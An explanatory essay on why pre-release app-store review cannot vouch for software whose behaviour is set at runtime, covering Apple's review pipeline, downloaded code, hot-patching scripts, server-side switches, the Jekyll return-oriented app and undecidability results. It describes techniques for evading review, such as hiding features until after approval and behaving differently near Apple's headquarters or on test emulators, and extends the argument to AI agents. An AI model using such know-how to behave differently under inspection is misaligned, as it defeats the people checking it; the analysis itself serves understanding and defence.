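# Why pre-deployment review fails for software whose behaviour is decided at runtime

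## What does review before release check?

An app store is an online catalogue from which people install software on a phone, tablet or computer. Apple and Google, which make the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, each run one and inspect apps before offering them to the public. This is a form of pre-deployment review, in which a store, regulator or certifier examines a product before users can get it. Approval gives people a reason to install programs written by strangers. But at runtime, when an app is running on a user's device or on a server, it may use data, settings or code that the reviewers never saw. How far users can rely on approval of such software depends first on what the reviewers examine.

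Apple's app review is unusually well documented. In 2021 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, took Apple to trial over its control of iPhone software, and the case, Epic Games v. Apple, made public internal documents and sworn testimony about the process.

### From submission to installation

The developer of an app that reminds drivers when their parking meter is about to run out must first register with Apple. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company verifies the real-world identity of the person or business, then issues a certificate for signing software. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark to a program so that a device can later check that the code is what Apple approved. The identity check can itself stop a submission, and Apple relies on it to deter people from submitting malware, since their names would be attached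 to it.

The developer then uploads the package, along with a description, screenshots and a privacy policy. According to *App Review*, an Apple guide for developers, the app also needs a "purpose string" wherever it accesses user data. This is the sentence users read when the app requests access. If the app has a login, the developer supplies a working demo account. If it needs unusual hardware, the developer may have to send a demo video or the hardware itself. Reviewers therefore see the app partly under conditions that its developer has arranged.

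Software examines the package before any person does. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021), a report from the trial, describes a tool called Mercury that performs static analysis (examining a program's code without running it) and dynamic analysis (observing the program as it runs). The static checks cover the app's size, keywords, description, in-app purchases and entitlements (a signed list of the protected system features the app may use). The dynamic tests record battery use, file access, and requests for the camera or microphone. According to 9to5Mac, this stage also flags apps that call private system functions Apple keeps for its own software or that closely resemble an app already in the store.

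The parking app shows why a store wants both kinds of analysis. Suppose it contains two instructions. When it opens, it requests the day's parking tariffs from the developer's server and displays whatever comes back. When the battery falls below 20%, it sends the car's location to that server so that the driver can find the car from another device. Static analysis finds both instructions in the code, whatever the phone's charge, but it can't show what the server will send back because that isn't in the package. A dynamic test records the server's reply, but it misses the location upload if the test phone stays fully charged. A tester using both methods can find the low-battery instruction in the code, simulate a nearly empty battery, and record what the phone sends, but neither method can show what tariffs the server will send next month.

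Human reviewers then claim a batch of apps through a web portal, try each one on a device, compare it with Apple's guidelines, and accept it, reject it or put it on hold, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Difficult App Store Decisions Determined by Executive Review Board* (2019), which drew on reporting by CNBC. The court in the Epic case thought a computer could not judge whether an app matches its marketing description or whether its requests for access make sense for its task. For example, a noughts-and-crosses game has no obvious need for the camera. Our parking app could justify asking for the driver's location but would struggle to justify asking for health data. Trystan Kosmynka, the Apple marketing director who testified about review, said his team had also found new kinds of threat and well-hidden features that the automated tools had missed.

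The remaining checks take place on the phone. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* explains that the system verifies the signature on executable code as each page loads into memory, to help ensure that the app has not changed since the user installed or last updated it. When the app starts, the system also refuses to load outside code libraries that carry another developer's identifier. It normally refuses to give apps memory that is both writable and executable, which makes it hard for an app to write new machine code and run it. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes one narrow exception, which requires an entitlement that only Apple holds. Safari uses this exception to compile the JavaScript in web pages.

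These checks establish which code is running, but very little about whether the code is good. Apple separates the two claims most clearly on the Mac, where it states that a valid signature proves nobody has tampered with the software since its developer signed it. Notarization, an automated scan, proves that Apple received a copy and found no known malware. The signature check does not apply to the parking tariffs, because they are data, or to any other text that a signed part of the app fetches and acts on.

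The sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on what a running app can reach. On an iPhone, each app has its own directory and cannot open files that other apps have stored, and the system's own partition is read-only. To reach anything else, the app must use services that Apple provides, and the system asks the user for permission to share sensitive items such as location or photos. Unlike the inspection, these limits apply to everything the app does, including things no reviewer anticipated. But once the driver has allowed access to location, the sandbox cannot distinguish a parking reminder from a sale of the driver's movements to a data broker.

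At the trial, Epic and Apple disagreed about how much the inspection adds to the sandbox. Epic's security expert, Dr. Mickens, argued that the operating system supplies the key protections and that review is only a secondary check. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, responded with the example of malware that poses as a dating app, asks for access to the user's photos, and then encrypts them for ransom. The operating system doesn't block the app because the user has granted it permission. The court sided with Apple on this point, finding that people often grant permissions by mistake and that human review plays a meaningful part in stopping such impostors. That seems right, but the argument holds only if the reviewer sees the same app that the user will.

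### Volume and speed

Fortune (2009) reported that Apple had 40 full-time reviewers for 8,500 new apps and updates a week, and that at least two of them looked at each one. Working 40 hours a week, a reviewer would have had less than six minutes per app. By the time of the trial, more than 500 people were handling about 100,000 submissions a week, or about twelve minutes each. CNBC's reporting suggests faster reviews, with reviewers expected to review 50 to 100 apps a day, or about five to ten minutes each over an eight-hour shift.

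The load has grown considerably since then. iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers* and 9to5Mac reported the 2017 and 2019 figures below, which came out at the trial. The 2024 figures come from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*, and the 2025 figures come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

| Year | Submissions reviewed | Rejected | Share rejected |
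|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 5,177,000 | about 1,690,000 | 33% |
| 2019 | 4,808,685 | 1,747,278 | 36% |
| 2024 | 7,771,599 | 1,931,400 | 25% |
| 2025 | 9,100,620 | 2,093,244 | 23% |

The 2025 total comes to about 175,000 submissions a week. At twelve minutes each, that would take roughly 875 full-time reviewers. It is hard to say whether Apple has that many, because its staffing figures do not count them separately. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which European law requires, lists 596 people working on content moderation. PPC Land puts the number at 687 on 30 June 2026, across four teams that also handle advertisements, fraud and intellectual property disputes. In the European report, Apple defines moderation as starting only once an app is public, so both counts may omit some reviewers who work solely on new submissions.

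Automation probably makes up part of the difference. In *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), Apple says it uses AI to spot malicious patterns, compare apps with one another, and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that human reviewers can concentrate on the harder cases. Turnaround has stayed fast. At the time of the trial, Apple's internal target was to finish half of all reviews within 24 hours, and it claimed to be finishing 96%. It now tells developers that 90% of submissions take less than a day. These figures include waiting time, so a developer may wait twenty hours for a ten-minute inspection.

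Reviewers mostly reject software that is unfinished or badly described. In 2025, about 1.35 million rejections cited the performance section of Apple's guidelines, while about 151,000 cited the safety section (one rejection can cite several sections). Apple attributes over 40% of unresolved problems to its rule on completeness, which covers crashes, placeholder text and missing information. Hidden or undocumented features accounted for just over 22,000 rejections, around 1% of the total. Developers can fix a rejected app and resubmit it, and Apple approved 387,087 submissions in 2025 after first rejecting them.

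The court warned against treating the share of apps rejected as a measure of rigour, since a store can reject apps wrongly as well as rightly. Nor does the fall from 36% to 23% show that review became less strict, because the submissions themselves may have changed. There is little direct evidence on how often review makes mistakes. Kosmynka testified that developers appeal fewer than 1% of rejections and that Apple upholds most of those decisions. But developers have no reason to appeal mistaken approvals, which are the mistakes that put users at risk. A former head of app review put the overall error rate at around 15% in 2015, which the court considered relatively small.

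### What approval assumes

Apple's approval applies on the user's phone only if what Apple inspected is what will act there. For a simple calculator, this is nearly true. For other software, it helps to distinguish three objects.

The submitted package is the file that the developer uploads. Unlike the running program and its effects, it stays fixed, so a store can copy it, search it, and have the phone confirm years later that its code is unaltered. The running program is that package plus everything it takes in at runtime, such as the user's taps, the time of day, and replies from a server. Dynamic analysis and the human reviewer both examine a running program, but only for a few minutes and with the inputs available that day. The program's effects are what happens in the world as a result, such as a driver avoiding a fine or a stranger learning where the car is. The sandbox and permissions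 block some harmful effects on the phone, but they can't control what the developer's server does with data after it leaves the phone.

An app can behave differently after its package passes review. Apple's records show that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review, often as ordinary games or utilities, and had then changed their behaviour to defraud people. Apple also checks apps after approving them. Its European report describes automated tools that look for such changes in published apps and pass their findings to human specialists.

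The three objects are much more loosely connected in an AI agent, a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The package may consist of written instructions, a list of tools, and either a model or the address of one on another company's server. An inspector can read the instructions and the list without learning which actions the agent will take, because the model works those out during each task from whatever it has just read, such as a request, a web page or an incoming email. A test run shows only what the agent did with the tester's inputs on that occasion. When the agent later sends a message, pays a bill or deletes a file, it may affect people and systems that the inspector never dealt with. If a parking app shows the wrong tariff, a patient reviewer could have found the instruction responsible in its package, but an agent's package may contain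 no such instruction to find.

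## How can an approved app do something its reviewers never saw?

Ordinary apps can also do things that a reviewer would find no instructions for in the package. The parking app already fetches its tariffs from a server after approval. With a small change, its developer could have it fetch new code the same way, or a setting that turns on a screen the reviewers never opened.

New behaviour can enter an approved app by five main routes. The phone's signature check passes each time, though for different reasons.

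| Route | What the reviewer had | What arrived after approval | Why the signature check still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded code | An app able to fetch and run other programs | A program from a server | On Android, the check covered the installed package and nothing the app loaded later |
| Scripts and hot patches | An app with a script engine and a first script | A replacement script | The engine was unchanged, and the script counted as data |
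| Server-side switches | All the code, some of it dormant | A setting | Nothing in the package changed |
| New paths through approved code | All the code, including a deliberate flaw | Data that exploited the flaw | The instructions were unchanged, and only their order differed |
| Code generated on the device | A program that produces other programs | The input to that program, or nothing at all | The check covered the generator but not its output |

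One app may combine several of these routes, and honest developers rely on most of them.

### Downloaded code

Dynamic code loading means fetching and running program code that was not in the package submitted for review. In 2013 most Android apps were written in Java and ran on a part of the system called the Dalvik virtual machine. An app could use Dalvik to load extra code from a file, which could come from the phone's storage, another app or the internet. Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues (2014) found in *Execute This!* that Android checked neither where such a file came from nor whether anyone had tampered with it. The loaded code ran in the app's sandbox with the app's permissions, so if a game had permission to read the user's contacts, any code it downloaded could read them too.

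The signature on an Android package also proved less than Apple's does. Android accepted certificates that developers had made themselves, so a valid signature showed only that an update came from the same developer as the original, not that Google had approved either.

Since February 2012, Google had been scanning every app submitted to its store with a tool called Bouncer. Google did not publish how Bouncer worked, but earlier experiments by Oberheide and Miller suggested that it mainly ran each app on a simulated phone and monitored its behaviour. Poeplau's team tested whether Bouncer would reject an app that fetched its real content from elsewhere. Their app had a single screen with a download button and a log. Pressing the button downloaded and ran whatever program the team had put on its server.

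The team submitted this app in April 2013, and Google accepted it within about 90 minutes. The server's log contained no request from Bouncer for the program. By July, the app was still in the store and users had installed it 255 times, although nobody had advertised it. Those users weren't at risk, because the server responded only to the researchers' phones, and the program it sent did nothing except open the browser.

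The experiment tested whether Google looked at the code the app would go on to run, and Google did not. The program was harmless, so Bouncer did not let any malware through, and it would have found nothing wrong had it downloaded the file. Even if Bouncer had checked the file, the server could have sent a different one the next day. Poeplau and colleagues therefore called this a conceptual flaw in the way stores vet apps, which a better scanner would not remove.

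In a second test, the researchers used a sample from PJApps, a well-known family of Android malware. VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus products, returned detections from 33 of its 46 products. All seven products on a similar service, AndroTotal, also flagged the file. The researchers then submitted a small app that downloaded this file when opened and asked the user to install it. No product on either service flagged the app. Those on VirusTotal never contacted the server. Some on AndroTotal did, from three different addresses, but still passed the app. Their verdicts covered only the submitted app, even though most of the products could recognise the file it downloaded. This version is less stealthy than the first, because the user has to agree to the installation and must already have allowed apps from outside the store.

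A store could refuse every app that loads outside code. To see how many apps this rule would affect, the team wrote a static analysis tool and ran it on 1,632 apps picked at random from those with more than a million installations. The tool found code-loading techniques in 530 of them, almost a third.

That figure needs care because it includes 379 apps in which the tool found a call that starts another executable file, and developers mostly use this call to run programs that come with the system. Some of these apps contained the call only because they included a general Java library that uses it on other kinds of computer. Counts for the other four techniques add up to 321, with some apps counted more than once. The most common of the four, asking the system to install another package, appeared in 155 apps. So between 10% and 20% of these popular apps used at least one technique other than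 starting an executable file, which is still far too many for a store to treat loading code as a sign of malice.

The developers had ordinary reasons for it:

- Facebook used direct installation in April 2013 to try out new versions on selected users, at a time when Google's store offered no way to release an update to only some of them.
- Some apps shared a large framework that the user installed once, which saved space on the phone.
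- One messaging app loaded design themes and one game loaded extra levels. Add-ons of this kind usually contained executable code as well as pictures and text.
- Advertising companies supply code that sits inside thousands of other companies' apps. Waiting for each of those companies to publish an update is slow, so some advertising code fetched its own updates.

Self-updating advertising code can also let an outsider change an app against its developer's wishes. The researchers examined a game with five to ten million installations. Its advertising library downloaded updates over an unencrypted connection and did not verify who had sent them. On their own equipment, the researchers took over the connection and substituted their file, which ran with all of the game's permissions. More than 10,000 apps contained the same library. Its maker published a corrected version within days of hearing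 from the researchers. Of the 1,632 apps, 151 loaded code in a way that left them open to this kind of substitution. Apple's identity checks would do little to prevent this, because neither the game's developer nor the advertising company intended harm.

Google had just forbidden apps to replace their own program code outside its update system, but Poeplau's team doubted that a ban would work and proposed checking code when it was loaded. In their modified version of Android, Dalvik calculated a digital fingerprint of each file an app tried to load, and ran the file only if the fingerprint was on a list signed by a verifier the user had chosen to trust. Code that arrived after the app was approved would then need its own approval. This works for Java code, which has to go through Dalvik, but less well for native code, which consists of instructions for the phone's own processor. The modified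 system could check a native file when the app first loaded it, but once the file was running, it could bring in further instructions without going through Dalvik. The researchers left it to the verifiers to make sure in advance that native files wouldn't do this.

iPhones have never been this open. They refuse to run executable code without an accepted signature, so downloading a new program does an ordinary app no good. Developers who want to change an iPhone app without another review generally use scripts.

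### Interpreted scripts and hot patches

A script is a set of instructions carried out by another program, called an interpreter or engine. The phone's processor runs the engine, which came in the approved package and has a valid signature. The engine reads the script as data, so the signature check treats it like the parking tariffs. A new script can therefore change what the engine does without changing any signed page of code.

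Many apps contain a great deal of script from the start. React Native, for example, is a framework for building iPhone and Android apps from the same JavaScript code. According to *ReuNify* (2023), a study of such apps on Android, a build tool packs the developer's JavaScript into a single bundle, which an engine loads when the app starts. The reviewer receives the bundle but may not be able to examine it well. *ReuNify* found that the leading static analysis tools for Android overlooked React Native apps. Since 2022 the default engine has also compiled the script in advance into its own compact format, which is harder to analyse.

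Hot patching goes a step further by sending an installed app a replacement script, without submitting a new version. JSPatch, a free tool written by a Chinese developer, was one of the best known for doing this on the iPhone. Adding it to an app took seven lines of code, according to CIO's *Increasingly popular update technique for iOS apps puts users at risk*. The app could then fetch a JavaScript file from its developer's server, and JSPatch would convert the commands in it into Objective-C, the language of many iPhone apps, so a few lines of text could change how the app behaved. According to SecurityWeek's *iOS App Patching Solutions Introduce Security Risks*, which reported an analysis by the security company FireEye in 2016, more than 1,200 App Store apps contained JSPatch.

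The iPhone itself does not enforce all of Apple's restrictions, and as CIO explained, some depend entirely on app review. The ban on private system functions is an example. Apple's automated tools can flag a call to one in a submitted app, but a script the app downloads a month later never passes through them. In March 2017 Apple complained to a number of developers that their apps could load private functions this way, even if they had never done so. One developer posted the message on Apple's developer forum in a thread called *Message from Apple Review*. In it, Apple warned that the code, together with a remote resource, could make an app behave very differently from the version it had reviewed.

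FireEye described three ways someone could abuse JSPatch. A dishonest developer could submit a harmless app and send it a malicious script after approval. The maker of an advertising library could do the same to every app that contained the library, without the apps' developers knowing. An outsider could also intercept an unprotected connection and alter an honest developer's script on its way to the phone. FireEye worked out these hypothetical scenarios from how the tool operates, and the last two closely resemble what Poeplau's team had found in Android apps that loaded code.

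Most developers had less dramatic uses for the technique, such as same-day fixes for crashes affecting thousands of users. A developer in the forum thread had used CodePush, a Microsoft service that updates React Native apps, to fix a few critical bugs, and said the team had never used it to change what the app did. In another thread, *Warnings on the use of jsPatch*, a developer described sending bug fixes as scripts over an encrypted connection, with the app verifying the company's own signature on each script before running it. This protects well against interception, but Apple still hasn't reviewed the scripts, and the signature shows only that the developer wrote them.

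In its licence, Apple tried to separate acceptable scripts from unacceptable ones by their purpose. A passage that developers quoted in the thread allowed apps to download scripts if Apple's own engines ran them and the scripts did not change the app's primary purpose. JSPatch used one of those engines, so its supporters argued that it complied. But a reviewer who sees that an app contains JSPatch cannot tell whether next month's script will fix a crash or change the app's primary purpose.

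The App Store screenshots for "Collect Cards: Store box" suggested a simple manager for photos and videos, but for many of the people who installed it, the app was a pirate streaming service with films and series from Netflix, Disney+ and Apple's own TV service. It had been in the store for over a year, and in July 2024 it was the second most downloaded free app in Brazil. 9to5Mac's *A deep dive into how developers trick App Store review* (2024) examined the code of several similar apps and found that they used React Native and CodePush. Apple had approved the apps with their basic functions, and the developers then sent an update containing the streaming service.

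The apps also checked each user's location. When the journalists made one of them register its location as San Jose, a few miles from Apple's headquarters, it never showed its hidden interface. Reviewing the app again after the update therefore might not have helped. A reviewer in California could have opened it on the day it reached second place in Brazil and seen only a photo manager. 9to5Mac recalled that Uber was accused in 2017 of using a similar location check to switch off its app's tracking code around Apple's headquarters. Other apps check whether they are running on a simulated phone, a likely sign of a test, and behave differently if they are. Apple removed Collect Cards after the first report, but other versions of the same app soon appeared under different developer accounts.

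*Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on inspecting apps, reports that commercial tools for hot patching are still widely used even though the main stores restrict them. It adds that the stores and researchers still have no systematic way to detect these tools inside an app, and often have to rely on indirect signs such as the developer's details or the description in the store.

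### Server-side switches

With a server-side switch, the app package contains all the code from the start. A setting on the developer's server turns a feature on or off, and the app reads it at startup or while running. The phone receives no new executable code after approval, so this is the hardest of the five routes to object to on technical grounds.

Epic Games often used such switches in *Fortnite*, which checked Epic's servers for new settings and content. Since joining the App Store, the company had turned on hundreds of features this way, some of which came and went every week. The code for a Saturday event in the game could go out beforehand in an ordinary update and stay dormant until Epic's server activated it. Epic called these changes hotfixes, although many of them were not bug fixes.

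In 2020 Epic used the same mechanism against Apple. *Fortnite* players bought a virtual currency through Apple's payment system, and Apple kept 30% of the price. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, wanted to end this arrangement and devised a plan called Project Liberty. Epic would submit a version of the game with its own payment option hidden inside, wait for approval, and then turn the option on. It planned to do this when the game could go about three weeks without another update, presumably because it expected Apple to stop approving updates. Beforehand, Epic's security staff tried to break into its code to make sure Apple could not work out what the hidden part was for.

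Epic put a direct payment option in version 13.40 of *Fortnite* on 3 August 2020. It did not tell Apple about the option, and Apple approved the update. Early on 13 August, Epic's server sent a signal that turned the option on, and iPhone players could pay Epic directly. Apple removed the game from its store later that morning.

Removal stopped new downloads, but the payment option still worked on phones that already had the game. Epic collected $12,167,719 through it from iPhone players between August and October. The court later found that Epic had broken its contract and ordered it to pay Apple 30% of that money, or about $3.65 million, plus 30% of any such revenue it collected afterwards.

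Apple's reviewers had the code for Fortnite's payment option ten days before anyone used it, whereas the Collect Cards package they approved did not contain the finished product. A sufficiently thorough reading of version 13.40 could have found the dormant option. But it would have been one dormant feature among many in a very large game, and reviewers could not have determined from the code alone when Epic would activate it, or whether it ever would. Testing the features one by one isn't enough either, because switches combine. An app with just 20 independent on/off switches has more than a million possible configurations, and a reviewer sees whichever one the server selects that day.

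In *Mobile App Rewrites via Dual Boot*, Meta engineers Nijhara, Saluja and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger, legitimate switch, in which the company replaced an entire iPhone app while people went on using it. Companies usually have to release a rewritten app either as a sudden update for everyone or as a separate product, which starts with no users and no ratings. Meta instead put the old and new apps in a single package. The first launch always started the old app, which requested the user's group assignment from a server in the background and stored it on the phone. Each later launch began by reading that assignment, then started whichever app the server had chosen.

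Meta moved its users across in waves, from 1% to 10%, then half and finally everyone, pausing to look for faults. It kept a small group on the old app for as long as the comparison ran, and people in some groups could switch back if they disliked the new one. Once the results were good enough, the engineers dropped the old app from the next release. The store listing stayed the same throughout the ten months.

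Under this design, a reviewer who installs the package on a clean phone and opens it once will see the old app, even if the server has already assigned that phone to the new one. To see the new one, the reviewer has to be in the right group and close and reopen the app. A developer can solve this by telling the store about both versions and supplying an account that reaches each. Epic chose not to do this. The two cases are otherwise similar, since both packages contain a dormant section and a check of the server's response. They differ in what the feature did and whether the store knew about it, and code signing affects neither.

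### New paths through approved code

In all the cases so far, something was missing from the package or lay dormant inside it. Wang, Lu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology showed in *Jekyll on iOS* (2013) that neither is necessary for an approved app to do harm. They built an app in which every instruction was present and had an acceptable purpose. The harm came from running the instructions in an order that did not exist when Apple reviewed the app.

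The paper's example is a greeting card app that downloads cards from a server, reads the user's address book, and sends cards to the people in it. If sending fails, the app reports the error to the server. Each step is reasonable, including reading the address book. A reviewer worried about privacy would look for a path through the program that passes the contacts to the server, but wouldn't find one. The contacts go to the part that sends cards, and only a short error message goes to the server.

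However, the order of a program's steps depends on data as well as on its instructions. While it runs, the program stores in memory where to continue after the current step, and the signature doesn't cover this data. Certain programming errors allow incoming data to overwrite it, and attackers have long used such errors to take over other people's software. Wang's team planted one in their own app. In the greeting card example, a specially prepared card would make the app read the address book, jump straight to the step that reports errors, and send the contacts as if they were the error message. The app would then continue as normal.

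Even a reviewer who had followed every path in the submitted program would have missed the harmful path, which appears only when the server sends the prepared data. Code signing does not prevent the attack, because the app runs only instructions that Apple signed. The rule against memory that is both writable and executable does not prevent it either, because the app writes no new instructions.

For the experiment, the team modified an open-source news reader and submitted it to Apple, which approved it after seven days. They downloaded it to their own test devices as soon as it appeared, then removed it from the store. Apple's download figures later confirmed that nobody else had installed it. They also set their server to send the harmful data only to particular internet addresses. They had described the attack to Apple in March 2013, five months before publishing. In *Greetz from academe*,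 a column for security specialists, Aycock (2014) commended their care. He was less impressed that a malicious app could get through, since no general procedure can sort all harmful programs from harmless ones, and was more interested in how it was done.

Once the team sent the data, the news reader could record video without the owner noticing. It could also post on Twitter, dial any number, switch Bluetooth on and off, and read the codes that identify a phone. All of this worked on iOS 6, then the current version of Apple's system. On iOS 5, the app could also send emails and text messages and force the phone to restart.

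In iOS 5, an app that offered to send a text message could reach the code behind the "Send" button. In iOS 6, Apple moved the message screen into a separate process that the app could not touch, so only the user could press the button. This stopped Wang and colleagues from sending messages secretly, even though review was no better at spotting their app. But operating-system limits like this do little against misuse of a permission that the user has already granted, such as the parking app's access to location.

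This was a single app, approved once under the review process of 2013. It shows that the method could work, but not how often a similar app would get through. The researchers also admitted that a reviewer might have found traces of the method. To save effort, they had included some of the pieces they needed as code that the normal program never used, which an inspection can find and remove. They argued that they could have taken all the pieces from parts of the app that did legitimate work, but they did not build that version.

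### Code generated on the device

The last route is to run instructions that don't exist until the phone generates them. Web browsers do this routinely with the JavaScript in web pages. Running JavaScript through an interpreter is fairly slow, so the browser translates the parts that run most often into machine code and runs that instead. Nobody can sign this machine code in advance, because it depends on the page the user has just opened. On the iPhone, Safari can run it only because of the exception described earlier, which lets the browser use memory that is both writable and executable. Apple can examine Safari's translator thoroughly and still not know what machine code it will produce from a page published tomorrow.

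This arrangement is safe only if the exception stays narrow, and for a time it was wider than Apple intended. A security researcher, C. Miller, found a fault in the iPhone's code signing that let an ordinary app obtain the same kind of memory. He showed that an app could pass review with no malicious code in it and then generate some while running. Apple promptly fixed the fault. Wang and colleagues, who describe the episode, designed their own attack not to depend on this kind of fault, which Apple could fix with an update.

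An Android app can ship with its code encrypted and decrypt it on the phone. Wu and colleagues describe commercial services that do this for developers who want to make their apps harder to copy or tamper with. The package consists of a small loader and a block of encrypted data, and readable instructions appear only in memory, when the app starts. The reviewer receives the whole program, but static analysis of the package will find little more than the loader. A test run can reveal the rest, unless the app also checks whether it is running on a simulated phone, as many of these protected apps do. Other services translate the developer's program into an invented instruction format and supply an interpreter for it, so the reviewer must first work out the format.

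The package determines still less of an app's behaviour when the app contains generative AI, even if the app produces no machine code. Wu and colleagues discuss a study of 149 open-source Android apps that use large language models. Most are chatbots, but others manage tasks or respond to spoken commands. Some carry a small model in the package. Others send the user's words to a model on a server run by a company such as OpenAI or Google, which can replace that model without any change to the app. In either case, the app may display the model's reply or act on it. A reviewer who tests a browser with a particular web page can expect the page to do much the same thing tomorrow. Repeating the same test on one of these apps may give a different result, because the model can reply differently to the same request even when the developer has sent nothing new and the signed code is the same.

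## Could a more thorough review have caught it?

Apple's reviewers probably spent only minutes on Collect Cards before approving it, so an obvious remedy is to give them more time. Whether this would help depends on why a review fails, and there are three main causes:

- The code or input that will determine the app's behaviour does not exist yet, or is somewhere the reviewer can't see it.
- The reviewer has everything, but no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.
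- The reviewer tries the app under conditions that differ from those in which people will use it.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), warn against confusing a lack of information with a lack of computing power. If a security mechanism cannot observe the relevant events, no other mechanism with the same view will do better, but a different mechanism might succeed where the first observes those events and can't work out what follows from them.

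### Missing code and inputs

Suppose two developers submit parking apps whose packages are identical byte for byte. Each app fetches a script from its developer's server every morning and runs it. One server will only ever send corrections to the tariffs. The other will do the same until next month, then send a script that uploads the user's contacts. A reviewer who looks only at the package must reach the same verdict on both apps. Approving both lets in the harmful app, and rejecting both keeps out the harmless one. Unlimited time to study the package would not solve this problem, and the argument does not depend on any theorem about computers.

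A reviewer can look beyond the package, for example at the developer's record or at what the server sends today. These checks may well make the reviewer more likely to catch a problem, but they cannot show what the server will send next month, which the developer may not have decided yet.

The reviewer could instead ask what the app could do if it received the worst possible input. For an app that runs downloaded scripts, the answer is easy to find but not much use, because the app could do anything its engine and the sandbox allow, and so could any web browser. The question is more useful when the app's instructions are fixed. The code for Epic's payment option was already in version 13.40 of *Fortnite*, so a reviewer could in principle have found that some reply from the server would turn it on.

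The news reader that Wang and colleagues got past Apple's review is a harder case, because the harmful path through its code did not exist yet. A reviewer would have to find the deliberate flaw and then work out what an attacker could do with it. More time and better tools would help, but no tool can do this for every program.

### Undecidable questions

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always correctly decide whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. This limit doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so it is easy to check whether an app's code contains the word "location". But the same kind of limit applies to deciding whether the app would ever send the phone's location to a server, because that depends on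 how the app behaves.

The proof builds on a result from 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains how to get from there to malware. Applied to our parking app, the argument goes like this:

1. Assume that someone has built a perfect detector, which always correctly reports whether an app would upload the phone's location.
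2. Take any program P and build an app that first runs P, with all of P's own uploads blocked, and then uploads the location.
3. This app uploads the location if P finishes, and never does so if P runs forever.
4. The detector's verdict on the app therefore reveals whether P finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every P, so the perfect detector can't exist.

We block P's own uploads because P might otherwise send the location itself and then run forever, and we couldn't tell from the detector's verdict whether P finishes. The same argument works for almost any other behaviour.

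Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reached a similar conclusion more directly. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into their code. Suppose a procedure D correctly sorts all programs into viruses and non-viruses. Someone could then write a program that contains D, runs it on the program's own code, and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". D is wrong about this program whichever result it gives, because the program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless.

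Cohen also considered whether a detector could watch what programs do instead of reading their code. His counterexample was a compiler, which translates other programs into a form the computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, but it does this only when given particular inputs. To know when that will happen, the detector has to recognise those inputs, which are themselves programs, so it must again judge programs by their code. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur, who reviewed such results, list detecting trigger-based behaviour as an undecidable problem, along with detecting when a program unpacks hidden code as it runs, as the encrypted Android apps do.

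These theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory, and Evans notes that the halting problem is solvable in theory for any real machine. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs for long enough without finishing, it must repeat a state and will then loop forever. This is little help in practice, because a program with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

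The theorems concern only methods that must work for every program. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. Cohen accepted that some scheme can detect any given virus, although some other virus can then get around that scheme. Apple approved Collect Cards because the streaming service was missing from the package, not because of Rice's theorem. Even a perfect detector, if one could exist, would have passed the package.

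### Rejecting good programs to keep out bad ones

A reviewer can accept only the programs it can prove safe and reject all the others, including some that would have done no harm. Computer scientists call this a conservative check, and it doesn't require classifying every program correctly.

Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that every program must eventually finish. No procedure can enforce this rule exactly, but a checker could accept only programs that finish within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the checker can try every possible input of that length. It will never accept a program that runs forever, but it will reject one that finishes in 101 steps. Even this check is possible only in theory, because there are about 10³⁰ inputs to try if each symbol can take just two values.

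Practical conservative checks look for narrower properties and use cleverer methods. In the 1990s, for example, web pages began sending small Java programs to visitors' computers. In *Java bytecode verification*, Leroy describes the computer's check of this downloaded code as a crucial part of its security. Linux has a similar check for eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before such a program can run, a part of the kernel called the verifier must prove that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), the verifier checks the program one instruction at a time, follows every path, and tracks what it can prove about each value. If any proof fails, it rejects the program.

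This catches many dangerous programs, but it also causes a lot of trouble for people who have written safe ones. The same paper describes a correct program, only a few lines long, that adds one to a number. The verifier rejected it because of how the compiler had translated it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get their programs past the verifier. The original program had been safe in every case. Because the study selected changes that dealt with verifier problems, we can't use it to estimate how often safe programs are rejected, but we can see how developers respond. The most common solution, in 27 cases, was to break a large program into smaller ones. The developers of one data-caching tool had to split their code into seven programs.

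Another approach is proof-carrying code, in which the developer supplies a mathematical proof that the program is safe and the recipient's computer only has to check it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. This approach also partly avoids the limits set by the theorems. Hamlen and colleagues note that some policies are undecidable for code alone but decidable for code that comes with a proof, although a safe program without a proof still fails the check.

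*Keel* (2026) reports that two projects have brought a limited form of this idea to Linux, allowing the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it had previously rejected. But a conservative check rules out false approvals only if the checker itself is correct. While formalising the part of the kernel that checks the proofs, Keel's developers found 13 previously unknown bugs in it, some of which could lead it to accept unsafe programs. The verifier has the same weakness, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes a large body of code that changes with every release, in which a single logical error can let a malicious program through.

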